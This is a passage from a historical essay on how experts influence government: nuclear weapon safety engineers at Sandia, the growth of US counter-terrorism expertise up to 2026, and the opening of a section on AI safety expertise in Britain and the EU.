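or about one per cent, which no official could defend in public. Sandia's engineers had in fact been designing for one in a million per accident.

In March 1968 Walske issued new limits on the chance of a nuclear explosion before launch. In normal storage and handling, the limit was one in a billion for each warhead over its whole life, or one in 100,000 across 10,000 warheads. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it was one in a million for each warhead in each accident, so the national risk depended on the number of accidents. By a later count, more than a thousand American weapons had been in accidents or lesser incidents between 1950 and 1968. If all of these events had been severe and every weapon had met the new limit, the total risk of a nuclear explosion would have been about one in a thousand.

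Walske issued the new limits less than eight weeks after the Thule crash, but he and Sandia's engineers had been working on them since 1967, so the crash can only have hurried them along. The limits applied to future designs and did not require anyone to change the bombs already in service. Walske told the commission that he did not expect the limits to add time or cost to new bombs.

### Making a weapon fail safely

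Before the Thule accident, Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's branch in Livermore, California, wrote a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He pointed out that far more of Sandia's staff assessed whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers recalled the memo, kept one copy on file and told him to support his case with specific examples. He did, but his department manager, Robert Peurifoy, who would later lead the campaign to fix the older weapons, declined to publish the new version. A vice-president, Jack Howard, circulated it to reviewers anyway. In February 1968 Howard called the managers together for what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety.

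That July, Howard set up a nuclear safety department and put Stevens in charge. Stevens saw the job as a bet that he could make weapons safer by orders of magnitude in about two years. If he failed, the department would disband.

Stevens's staff first tried to calculate the risk. They drew the circuits of an imaginary electric stove, with switches like those in an early bomb, so that an outside contractor could analyze it without seeing classified information. Sandia's fastest computer found far more ways for the stove to fail than anyone could check. Stevens had also seen military contractors produce probabilities as low as one in a hundred billion for events on which nobody had data.

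Past accidents were not much help in estimating the risk either. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser in *Command and Control* (2013), Stevens knew of 23 weapons that had been in fires without exploding. But if each fire had carried a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one-in-eleven chance that all 23 ended safely. The record was therefore compatible with a risk 100,000 times higher than Walske's limit.

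So Stan Spray, who ran one of the department's divisions, had his staff burn, crush and short-circuit weapon parts to see what happened. They found that the plastic insulating a circuit board chars in a fire and starts to conduct electricity. Current could then flow unpredictably between circuits that were designed to be separate. Sandia therefore asked to halt production of one new warhead after about five units so that it could add fuses.

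Since they could not predict how a whole weapon would behave in a fire, the engineers looked for a few parts whose behaviour they could predict. By mid-1969 they had the outline of a design with three features:

- A *unique signal* arms the weapon. Older bombs needed only a 28-volt direct current, which damaged wiring in an aircraft might supply by accident. The new switch opens the way only to a particular pattern of pulses that a fire, a lightning strike or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce.
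- *Strong links* are tough switches in a barrier around the firing circuit. They keep out all electricity until the unique signal arrives.
- *Weak links* are parts that the weapon needs in order to fire, built to break down before the strong links do.

Suppose that a strong link survives up to 600 degrees and a weak link stops working at 300 (the figures are invented). As a fire heats the bomb, the weak link fails first, so the bomb can no longer fire by the time the strong link fails and lets in stray current. The engineers need to know only that the two parts will get hot together and fail in the right order, which they can test. They don't have to know how the fire started or where the current came from.

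None of this stops the ordinary explosive from going off and scattering plutonium. In 1972 a group from Sandia and Los Alamos recommended replacing it with insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to detonate by fire or impact. Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so weapons that use it are larger and heavier.

### The letter of 1974

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and read all the accident reports he could find. He later said he had not known about many of the accidents because he had no access to the information, despite his clearance and years of designing the weapons involved. He ordered his designers to use the new safety features in every new weapon, but he needed other people's agreement to add them to weapons already in service.

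Sandia's own managers were the first to oppose the repairs. At a meeting in February 1974, two vice-presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that asking for repairs would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Howard, who had started the safety department, stayed out of the argument. Glenn Fowler, the vice-president Peurifoy worked for, went ahead anyway. In April he and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons division, but Graves did nothing.

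In November Fowler put the case to Graves in a letter that Peurifoy's staff had drafted. He asked for a ten-year programme to retire seven types of air-delivered weapon or fit them with the new features, and to replace four more. In the meantime, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risk of keeping these weapons on alert, and to limit the alert to missions that were "absolutely required for national security reasons". Peurifoy recalled that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because officials could no longer claim that nobody had told them.

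The Pentagon could refuse because a 1961 order from President Kennedy had made it responsible for finding and solving safety problems with the weapons in its custody. The commission could take part, and any dispute the two could not settle was to go to the President. Fowler and Peurifoy apparently never reached an official willing to refer this one to the White House.

Don Cotter was the official best placed to help. He had succeeded Walske at the Pentagon and had helped found Sandia's safety work around 1960. But when Cotter and Graves came to Sandia to see Spray's burned circuit boards, they reacted so angrily that, in Stevens's words, "their comments defied reason". According to Schlosser, Cotter told the engineers, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe. Who do you guys think you are?" Cotter's background in safety evidently did not make him sympathetic once he was responsible for the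 weapons.

The government responded formally by studying the matter. Stevens calls the studies mostly delay, but he also praises the work. In 1975 and 1976, technical groups from the armed services and the laboratories rated the whole stockpile using a single method that Spray and a colleague had devised. The Pentagon therefore had a ranking that its own specialists had helped produce, but no official had to act on it.

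Spray and his colleagues kept showing people the burned boards. By the middle of 1985 they had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people, and by 1990 the total audience was about 5,000. Most of these people worked at Sandia, so the briefings reached less of the government than the totals suggest. Only about 800 of the first 2,200 were outsiders, though they included generals and service secretaries. The briefings probably had their greatest effect on how Sandia's own designers worked.

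### What the engineers could stop

The engineers succeeded much sooner with new weapons. According to Schlosser, no new bomb or warhead could enter the stockpile until Peurifoy signed for it, and he refused to sign for any that lacked the safety features. A version of the B61 bomb with the new electrical system entered service in 1976, a version that also had insensitive explosive followed in 1979, and the first missile warhead with both came in 1981. The armed services did not object much, as long as they did not have to alter their aircraft, retrain their crews or spend their own money.

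Formal dissent could also work. The groups that reviewed each weapon system for safety had to record minority opinions in their reports, and members filed about 50 between 1960 and 1975. Each group usually had only one civilian member, yet civilians submitted more than 90 per cent of these opinions. In 1970 a reviewer, Richard Shay, warned that a knowledgeable crew member could get past a metal shield and launch a Polaris missile from a submarine. The Navy proposed quick fixes, and the two reviewers who had sided with Shay withdrew. He persisted, showed officials how easily someone could cut through the shield, and eventually got Walske to hear him. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. Unlike the differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, his dissent concerned a system that still needed approval.

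But once a weapon was in service, its users could disable a safety feature. The Air Force wanted to carry one model of the B61 on F-4 fighters in Europe, but these ageing planes weren't equipped to send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it as late as possible, when they entered the code that unlocked the bomb. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the switch when crews loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on peacetime alert with one of the bomb's two safety features disabled.

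Peurifoy was willing to be devious to solve this sort of problem. When the Strategic Air Command finally agreed to put coded locks on its bombs, its planes needed new control boxes, which Sandia was to make. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy quietly had the equipment for sending the unique signal built into them.

### The military's case

Officers had good reasons to distrust safety devices. A nuclear force is meant to deter an attack, so a device that might leave it useless was dangerous. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory used a mechanism to make the W47 submarine warhead safer, but it worked so badly that the Navy had almost no confidence the warheads would explode if fired. Livermore spent four years trying to fix the warheads, and in the end the Navy had to replace them all. Early coded locks ran on batteries that could go flat without warning, and then nobody could unlock the weapon.

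They also objected to the cost. The White House budget office put the price of repairing the two most widely used Air Force bombs at $360 million, and the Defense Nuclear Agency warned that repairs would take money from future weapons. The repairs would have cost less than 4 per cent of the $10 billion or more that the Air Force planned in 1979 to spend putting cruise missiles on its B-52s. Still, the agency was right that repairs and new weapons would compete for money. Work on one of the bombs, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

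The accident record had improved as well. The government counted 31 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1968 and only one between then and 1990, apparently mainly because bombers no longer flew with live weapons. By the late 1980s the Air Force could fairly say that it had better fire precautions and would soon retire its few remaining old weapons, but Sandia's vice-presidents had also said in 1974 that replacements were coming. Even a 1980 Air Force study that disputed Sandia's claim of unpredictability recommended repairing the Mark 28 quickly and taking extraordinary steps against fire in the meantime.

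The history of the coded locks suggests that the military could have given way much faster. In December 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe and worried about who really controlled the American weapons there. Their scientific adviser, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, knew that Sandia had a coded switch. By June 1962 Kennedy had ordered locks for all the American nuclear weapons that supported NATO, and the Atomic Energy Commission had an extra $23 million to make them. Many officers resented the locks, and some still did decades later. This took eighteen months, because a powerful committee wanted the locks, the President ordered them and the money came from outside the services' budgets. (Without such an order, the Strategic Air Command held out against locks on its own bombs for almost 20 years.)

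Fowler and Peurifoy had none of these advantages, and their timing was bad. The law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission passed a month before Fowler sent his letter, and Congress dissolved the Joint Committee in 1977. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had worked on weapons policy in the White House, thinks the commission at its strongest would have had the old weapons fixed sooner. If he is right, the split that helped reactor safety experts probably hurt weapon safety experts, because it removed the civilian agency most able to stand up to the Pentagon.

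### How the refusal ended

On 15 September 1980 a B-52 carrying twelve nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, later told a closed Senate hearing that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been "worse than Chernobyl". Three days after the fire, a fuel leak led to an explosion in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, which killed an airman and threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Haas's theory predicts that leaders would then have turned to the people who had been warning them. The Air Force improved firefighting at its bomber bases, but it did not withdraw the older weapons.

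The worst of those was now the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52s carried. Its W69 warhead had neither the new electrical system nor insensitive explosive. According to Schlosser, the Strategic Air Command still had about a thousand of these missiles on alert bombers.

In 1988 the Energy Department set up a panel to review how it managed weapon safety. Peurifoy was a member and helped recruit Moe as chairman. By then Moe was a private consultant, so no agency or general could damage his career. His panel used the SRAM-A as its example of bad management and concluded that "attention to safety has waned". He presented the report around the Pentagon and the Energy Department, but again nothing happened.

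Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in the spring of 1989, and Peurifoy got half an hour with him. He showed Glenn a picture of the Grand Forks fire, a list of the officials he and his colleagues had already briefed, and Moe's report. When Glenn asked what the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, thought about it, Peurifoy said that Watkins did not know. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to raise it with him.

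Watkins then sent for Moe, whose presentation alarmed Watkins's staff so much that they asked him to change it, but he refused. Moe remembers that Watkins saw at once how embarrassing an accident would be for the President, and said he would speak to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Watkins was the first official in fifteen years who was both willing to press the issue and senior enough to raise it with Cheney as an equal.

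Even then Cheney's department commissioned another study. Sandia's outgoing president signed a letter about the missile but softened the wording and sent it to a lower-ranking official to avoid a quarrel with the Energy Department. When Energy officials wanted to mention the SRAM-A in their annual safety report to President Bush, the Pentagon held up the report for more than three months, according to R. Jeffrey Smith of the Washington Post. Watkins used this dispute to win a new safety committee that he controlled.

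In May 1990 the Post published a series of articles by Smith about the missile, and committees of both houses of Congress held hearings. Cheney temporarily took the SRAM-A off alert in June and made the decision permanent in December.

The House Armed Services Committee also appointed three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine weapon safety. In December they recommended using the new electrical system and insensitive explosive throughout the stockpile, and expressed concern that problems known "for at least a decade remained unattended for so many years". Drell and Foster had publicly disagreed about missile defence in 1969, when Foster worked for the Pentagon, so their agreement was hard to dismiss as the view of one faction.

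Persistence only partly explains why the SRAM-A came off alert. Peurifoy's evidence was ready when Glenn arrived, but the Cold War was ending, and the Air Force was giving up far less in 1990 than it would have in 1974. The missile would have come off alert about fifteen months later anyway, when Bush took all the bombers off alert in September 1991. The engineers' larger achievement was probably the long series of safer new weapons, which they did not need a senator's help to produce.

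Peurifoy, who had always worked within the system, told Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver. Moe points out that if Peurifoy had resigned to campaign in public, he would have lost his clearances, his knowledge of what was going on and his right to refuse a new design. Staying also had a drawback, since he received a poor performance rating in the year he briefed Glenn.

In 2012 Peurifoy wrote that every type of weapon in the American stockpile met the 1968 standards. Those standards cover only the risk of a nuclear explosion, and he noted that the Pentagon had no numerical limit on the risk of an accident that scatters plutonium. The W76 and W88 submarine warheads were designed with ordinary explosive, which let the Navy keep them light.

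### A board that the Secretary must answer

In 1988, the year of Moe's panel, Congress tried another way of dealing with ignored warnings by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Energy Department's reactors and plutonium plants. These made material for bombs without needing a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and several had serious safety problems. The President fills the board's five seats with the Senate's consent, and the board has its own technical staff.

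The board sends recommendations to the Energy Secretary and publishes them, but it can't shut down a plant. The Secretary must say publicly, normally within 45 days, whether the department accepts or rejects each recommendation, and must give reasons for any rejection. The board can repeat a recommendation that the Secretary rejects. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the President.

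Graves could respond to Fowler's letter with silence and then a study, but an Energy Secretary can't lawfully respond to the board that way. A Secretary can still accept a recommendation and then carry it out slowly. The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's work, so the board could not have issued a recommendation about the SRAM-A.

In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting what its staff and contractors could share with the board. The board objected, and at the end of 2019 Congress strengthened the board's legal right to enter plants and see information.

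## Counter-terrorism experts and the state, 1972 to 2026

Sandia's engineers could show an official what happened when they burned a circuit board, but counter-terrorism experts had no comparable demonstration. They have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, they need no degree or licence to practise, and before 1972 hardly anyone claimed to be an expert on it. Yet the American government eventually built a larger workforce with security clearances around counter-terrorism than around reactor safety or arms control.

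### Munich and a committee that met once

On 5 September 1972, members of the Palestinian group Black September took Israeli athletes and coaches hostage at the Munich Olympics. Eleven Israelis died, nine of them during a failed German rescue. An aide wrote to Henry Kissinger that the State Department did not know how to put pressure on the attackers, according to a memo listed in the department's *The Olympic Attack and the Anti-Terrorism Initiatives, September−December 1972*. Haas's theory starts from this kind of ignorance among officials.

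Twenty days after the attack, President Nixon set up the Cabinet Committee to Combat Terrorism. The secretary of state chaired it, and its members included the secretary of defense, the attorney general and the heads of the CIA and FBI. In the White House's *Action to Combat Terrorism* (1972), Nixon told the committee to coordinate the agencies' work, evaluate it and advise the budget office on what to fund. He also ordered agencies to comply with the committee's policies.

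The Cabinet Committee to Combat Terrorism met once. Early in 1975, Acting Secretary of State Ingersoll told President Ford that its members had "no compelling reason" to meet more often because a working group of officials kept them informed (*Memorandum From the Acting Secretary of State (Ingersoll) to President Ford*). The agencies went on running their own programmes. The working group held its ninety-first meeting in September 1975, and its chairman reported on Americans kidnapped in Ethiopia and Colombia (Fearey's minutes, *Ninety-first Meeting of the Working Group Cabinet Committee to Combat Terrorism*, 1975). President Carter's National Security Council abolished the committee in September 1977 and set up another working group, according to the Nixon Library's *FG 355 (Cabinet Committee to Combat Terrorism)*.

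The officials planned for threats well beyond hostage-taking, including radioactive "dirty bombs" and missile attacks on airliners, according to declassified papers described in an Associated Press article in the Sun Journal, *Nixon era task force foresaw terror threat* (2005). Robert Kupperman, the chief scientist of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, summed up their work in 1977 by warning that governments that neglected basic precautions would "continue to stand at the edge of an awful abyss". By then the cabinet members had lost interest, but officials who had to deal with a kidnapping every few weeks still wanted advice.

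### Index cards and a search team

Much of that advice came from the RAND Corporation. RAND says the cabinet committee asked it to examine recent trends in terrorism, and a team that included Brian Jenkins began recording attacks on index cards. Jenkins ran the research programme until 1989. According to RAND's *Terrorism Research* (2022), the cards grew into a database of more than 40,000 attacks, and the government copied it in the 1980s and added to it. The State and Defense departments also paid RAND for a confidential study of how to handle hostage situations.

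Jenkins's team needed a rule for deciding which events to record on cards. RAND's *Database Scope* defines terrorism by the nature of the act, which must be violence or a threat of violence, have a political aim, and be meant to frighten people and coerce someone. The targets are generally civilians. The perpetrator's identity and cause are not supposed to matter. But under the definition the perpetrator "can be a group or an individual", with no mention of governments, so an army that terrorised a village would probably not get a card.

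Small changes in such a rule can produce very different totals. In 2005 the new National Counterterrorism Center first reported 651 significant international attacks for 2004. A few months later it adopted a broader definition that included attacks by local people on their compatriots, and counted 3,192 attacks for the same year. It put the data on a public website and explained its method in reports such as its *2009 NCTC Report on Terrorism* (2010). Researchers could check the work, but they couldn't show that either total was correct.

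The government also needed people who could find a nuclear bomb. In May 1974 someone threatened to explode one in Boston unless the authorities paid $200,000. The Atomic Energy Commission sent scientists with radiation detectors, but they had trouble assembling their equipment and fitting it into rented vans. The threat was a hoax. That November General Ernest Graves ordered the commission's Nevada office to prepare to search for lost or stolen weapons and to respond to bomb threats, which led to the creation of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team.

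Most of the team's members worked at the weapons laboratories or for contractors and left their regular work when called. Specialists at Livermore first assessed whether the threat's author understood bomb design and seemed likely to act. If they thought the threat credible, searchers could carry detectors through a city in briefcases, vans and helicopters, looking for gamma rays and neutrons. If they found a device, another group would work out how it was built and try to disable it. By the early 2000s the team had assessed about 125 threats and deployed for about 30, all of them false alarms.

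Graves was the same general who had just received Sandia's letter about unsafe bombs and not acted on it. Both requests came from much the same community of weapons scientists, so distrust of their competence can't explain the different responses. A search team gave the government a new way to act against an outside enemy, whereas the letter asked the military to admit a fault and pay to correct it.

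### Who made the field?

In August 1961 Leon Bearden and his sixteen-year-old son hijacked an airliner and demanded to go to Cuba. The authorities treated them as criminals, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration worried about encouraging imitators. Stampnitzky uses the case in *Disciplining Terror*, her 2013 history of terrorism expertise, to show how much changed in the next fifteen years. By the end of the 1970s, officials and experts had grouped hijackings, kidnappings and bombings together and attributed them to a new kind of person, the terrorist. She argues that experts and the state together made terrorism a distinct problem. She accepts that the attacks were real, but thinks an increase in violence cannot by itself explain why people began to study it this way.

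The insurgency specialists whom the terrorism experts displaced were social scientists who had worked for the Pentagon. By 1966 the Pentagon was spending $6 million a year on their research, according to Stampnitzky. They explained revolts by social conditions and prescribed reforms as well as force. In 1965 the Pentagon cancelled Project Camelot, a huge study of the causes of insurgency, after a researcher exposed its military purpose, and defeat in Vietnam discredited much of the remaining research. An instructor who later asked the Army's special warfare school for its teaching material on insurgency learned that the school had thrown it all out in 1975 on orders from the Army's senior command. Federal money for terrorism research was still only about $250,000 by 1976, but the State Department and the cabinet committee used it to organise some of the first networks of researchers.

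The evidence for this history is unusually good. Stampnitzky interviewed 32 prominent experts, used government archives and collected data on more than 2,000 people who took part in 150 conferences between 1972 and 2001, according to a *Book Review* in the journal *Sociology*. She found a core group, some of whom called themselves the "terrorism mafia", but it could not keep self-proclaimed experts out of congressional hearings, television and academic conferences. The core group also could not agree on a definition of terrorism. A survey in 1988 found more than 100 definitions in use, and Jenkins told her that debates over definition were "the great Bermuda Triangle of terrorism research". In her article *Disciplining an Unruly Field*, she points out that researchers called their field a failure even while its funding and publications boomed.

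The lack of an agreed definition of terrorism did little harm to the experts' influence because the state didn't need one. An official negotiating with kidnappers wanted to know whether paying ransom encouraged more kidnappings, and could use a good answer whether or not scholars agreed that guerrillas in Algeria were terrorists. In an interview (Street, 2016), Lisa Stampnitzky discussed her finding that the state had been both the main sponsor and the main consumer of terrorism research, and suggested that more academics should write for the public instead.

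*The "Terrorism" Industry* (1989), by Edward Herman and Gerry O'Sullivan, made the harsher argument that Western governments, sympathetic think tanks and security firms promoted experts who applied the word "terrorism" to the West's enemies and rarely to violence by Western states or their allies. Some of the facts fit this argument. RAND's definition leaves out governments. According to a biography of Jenkins, he left RAND in 1989 and became deputy chairman of Kroll Associates, which helped companies deal with kidnapping and extortion.

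Stampnitzky rejects the industry theory because experts were more independent of the state, and more divided, than the theory implies. The theory also doesn't explain why some experts became influential while others with relevant knowledge did not. A dispute in the early 1980s supports her. The journalist Claire Sterling and several senior Reagan administration officials claimed that the Soviet Union was behind much of the world's terrorism, a conclusion that would have been useful to the White House. CIA analysts disputed it, which annoyed their director. Still, Herman and O'Sullivan explain better than she does why so few of the government's experts studied violence by governments.

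No recognisable community of terrorism experts existed before the government came looking for one, which supports Stampnitzky over Haas more clearly than any earlier case does. (The search team is an exception, since the bomb designers it drew on had been in the laboratories for thirty years.)

### From analysis to operations

After a series of hijackings and airport massacres in 1985, the CIA's director, William Casey, wanted an office that could act against terrorists as well as report on them. The agency opened its Counterterrorist Center in February 1986. The centre put analysts in the same office as the officers who recruited spies and ran operations, so an analyst who worked out where a suspect lived could pass the address to someone able to have him arrested. In 1996 the CIA set up a unit dedicated to tracking Osama bin Laden.

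At the White House, officials from the main agencies met in what became the Counterterrorism Security Group. Richard Clarke, a career official who had worked on arms control and military affairs at the State Department, chaired the group for most of the 1990s. He was as much an expert in how the government worked as in terrorism. In May 1998 President Clinton made him the first national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counter-terrorism. The post gave Clarke a seat on the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group on national security, whenever it discussed his subjects, which was highly unusual for White House staff. He could advise on agencies' budgets but could not spend their money or give them orders.

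### Clarke's memo

On 25 January 2001, five days after George W. Bush became president, Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser, that "we urgently need" the Principals Committee to review al-Qaeda, bin Laden's network. He attached a strategy paper and an earlier plan. He wanted decisions on, among other things, whether to arm the Northern Alliance, which was fighting the Taliban in Afghanistan, and how to respond to the bombing of the destroyer *Cole*, which had killed 17 American sailors the previous October.

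Rice kept Clarke in his job but decided that his group should report through a committee of deputies, as other groups did. The deputies discussed al-Qaeda on 30 April and several times that summer while officials drafted a wider strategy for the region. The Principals Committee did not discuss it until 4 September. That day Clarke wrote to Rice again, asking what officials would wish they had done if "hundreds of Americans lay dead in several countries, including the US". A week later, al-Qaeda's hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people.

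Clarke had a clearance, an office in the White House complex and regular contact with senior officials, but he could not force them to make decisions. When the CIA and the Pentagon argued over who should pay for armed Predator drones and who should fire them, he could only press them to agree. His access to information also had gaps. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, held an American visa, but did not have him watchlisted until late August 2001. Clarke later said that nobody told him Mihdhar was in the country.

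Rice told the 9/11 Commission that Clarke had sent her a set of ideas, not a finished plan, and that the administration had continued Clinton's policies while it prepared a more ambitious strategy. Commissioner Slade Gorton asked Clarke whether there was the remotest chance that adopting all his January recommendations immediately would have prevented the attacks, and he answered "No". His memo is therefore weak evidence that acting sooner would have saved lives, though it is good evidence that a coordinator had little power to make the government act.

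### What the 9/11 Commission proposed

The victims' families pressed for an independent inquiry, and Congress created one in November 2002. The 9/11 Commission had five Republicans and five Democrats, a staff with security clearances, and the power to demand documents and testimony. It concluded unanimously in its July 2004 report that different agencies had held information about parts of the plot and that nobody had been in charge of putting it together. It proposed a national intelligence director, who would oversee a National Counterterrorism Center responsible for joint analysis and planning. The commissioners did not want the centre to make policy or carry out its own plans.

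Congress adopted most of this in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The centre became a statutory body whose director the Senate must confirm. It analyses every agency's intelligence on terrorism, except for purely domestic cases, and keeps a shared database of known and suspected terrorists. Many of its staff are on loan from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, which helps the centre and those agencies understand what the other knows.

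The centre can also divide a counter-terrorism plan into tasks and assign them to departments. It might ask the Treasury to freeze a charity's bank accounts, for example, and the State Department to press a foreign government to arrest the organisers. But the act forbids it to direct the resulting operations, so if the Treasury is slow, the centre's director can only complain to the President or the intelligence director. Congress gave the centre more staff and much better access than Clarke had, but hardly any more power over other agencies.

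The better access did not guarantee that anyone would use it. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the American embassy in Abuja that he feared extremists were influencing his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab. The centre entered the son's name in its database, but no agency placed him on the no-fly list. On Christmas Day Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb hidden in his underwear, but the bomb failed to explode properly. The Senate Intelligence Committee identified 14 failures across the government and found that the centre was not adequately organised for its job.

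### The growth after 2001

The most detailed public count, published in 2010 by Dana Priest and William Arkin of the Washington Post, found 1,271 government organisations and 1,931 companies working on counter-terrorism, homeland security and intelligence, at about 10,000 places in the United States. An estimated 854,000 people held top secret clearances. The published intelligence budget was $75 billion, two and a half times its size just before the September 11 attacks. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center grew from about 300 people in September 2001 to about 2,000 ten years later, a tenth of the agency's staff. The Department of Homeland Security, which did not exist in 2001, now has about a quarter of a million employees, according to WXXI News' *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026).

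These figures overstate the number of new counter-terrorism experts. Many holders of top secret clearances work on China or submarines, and Homeland Security absorbed existing services such as the Coast Guard and the border inspectors. Individual analysts may also have become less influential as their numbers rose. Priest and Arkin found that analysts produced about 50,000 intelligence reports a year, so many that officials routinely ignored a large share.

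Clarke was the best-known person to have warned about al-Qaeda, but being right did not give him more authority. In October 2001 he moved to a White House post on computer security, and he left the government in early 2003. The attacks did bring money and staff to organisations that already worked on al-Qaeda, as Haas would expect.

### Threat estimates, watchlists and surveillance

Officials may face a commission of inquiry for underestimating a terrorist threat but rarely suffer for overestimating one. In 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that al-Qaeda might have as many as 5,000 operatives and supporters in the country. In a secret 2005 report, the FBI conceded that it had not identified a single true sleeper cell. The political scientist John Mueller has used this contrast to argue that the experts greatly exaggerated the danger.

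Mueller and Mark Stewart, an engineer who studies risk, tried to calculate what the response was worth in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They put the chance that terrorists would kill a given American in the United States at about one in 3.5 million a year. They then asked how many attacks would have to threaten the country each year to justify the $75 billion that the United States was spending annually on homeland security beyond its 2001 level. They assumed that this extra spending reduced losses by 45 per cent and that a typical attack, such as a large car bomb, would do $100 million of damage. The spending breaks even when the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed is

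$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 a year,

or more than four a day.

The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. The same formula would justify the spending if, without it, a nuclear explosion costing $5 trillion would happen in a city every thirty years. Mueller and Stewart think that is far too pessimistic, and most of the money went on measures such as airport screening and guards, which would do little to stop a nuclear bomb. Defenders of the spending also point out that the United States has suffered no attack comparable to those of 2001 since then. The programmes may deserve some of the credit, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them. Mueller and Stewart's estimate is valuable mainly because they state their assumptions, so a critic can change one and recalculate.

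Secrecy makes such checking difficult. Stampnitzky told Street that researchers struggle to find reliable data on "thwarted" plots, which are the government's best evidence of success. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, officials claimed that the agency's surveillance programmes had helped to disrupt 54 plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had security clearances, examined the secret files. In January 2014 it reported that it could find no case in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation.

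Two of the board's five members disagreed with its call to end the programme, partly because they thought the records might still prove valuable. The board viewed a separate programme aimed at foreigners abroad more favourably, finding that it had helped the government discover plots and unknown suspects. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to conduct formal business.

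The watchlists harmed people who could do little to defend themselves. In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford who was using a wheelchair. An FBI agent had misread a form and marked the wrong boxes, which put her on the no-fly list. The government fought her lawsuit for years, citing state secrets, until a judge ruled in her favour in 2014. According to documents that the Intercept published, the main watchlist had about 680,000 names by 2013, and the government had recorded no link to a known terrorist group for about 280,000 of them.

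Officials reply that they must list people before they can prove anything, and that someone can be dangerous without belonging to a known group. They can also point to Abdulmutallab, who boarded his flight with a bomb because nobody had listed him. That is a good argument for a low threshold, but a low threshold makes a reliable way of correcting mistakes more important. Ibrahim was not dangerous by any standard, and it took her nine years to find out why the police had stopped her.

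### The centre in 2026

The centre still has its legal duties, but it has had an unsettled year. Joe Kent, a former special forces soldier, became director in July 2025 after the Senate confirmed him by 52 votes to 44. Republicans praised his military and intelligence experience, and Democrats objected to his past ties to right-wing extremists. He resigned on 17 March 2026 over the war with Iran, saying the country "posed no imminent threat to our nation", according to Newsmax's *Counterterrorism Chief Resigns Over War, Says Iran 'Posed No Imminent Threat'* (2026). Few officials had better access to intelligence on terrorism, but his post gave him no means of stopping the war. By April the FBI was investigating him over alleged leaks of classified information, according to CBS News' *Trump aide Sebastian Gorka signals he's interested in top counterterrorism post* (2026). Joe Weirsky, a Marine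 veteran, took over as acting director.

In May, Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026) described the centre as "still reeling from a year of upheavals". Its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has been shrinking since 2025. In June the acting director, Bill Pulte, whom Trump had earlier chosen to regulate housing finance, dismissed six people and returned 45 to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). A source told CBS that they had no tasks or outdated ones. The office also put on leave a senior official who oversaw coordination, according to DiMolfetta's *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (2026).

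There is a respectable case for a smaller intelligence director's office. Steven Cash, a former CIA official and a severe critic of Trump, told NPR that the original plan was for the office to be very small. But the centre depends on borrowed staff, and a president can send them home without asking Congress to change the law. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, O'Neill (2026), also a former CIA official, worried that Pulte's appointment suggested the office might be serving a more political purpose than advising the President.

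By November the intelligence director was Jay Clayton, who also had AI policy duties and was about to run the White House cyber office temporarily (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). Trump had nominated Weirsky as the centre's permanent director, and the Senate Intelligence Committee scheduled his hearing for 18 November (Legis1, *Counterterrorism Chief Nominee To Be Vetted In Senate Hearing*, 2026).

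## AI safety expertise inside the British government and the European Union, 2023 to 2026

When the British government sought AI safety experts in 2023, a recognisable community of them already existed, whereas there had been no such community of terrorism experts in 1972. Researchers at AI companies, universities and small non-profits had studied for years how advanced AI might cause mass harm through misuse or by escaping human control, but few of them held official posts. Britain hired some of these researchers and delayed legislation. The European Union first passed a law, then looked for experts to help enforce it.

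### A start-up inside government

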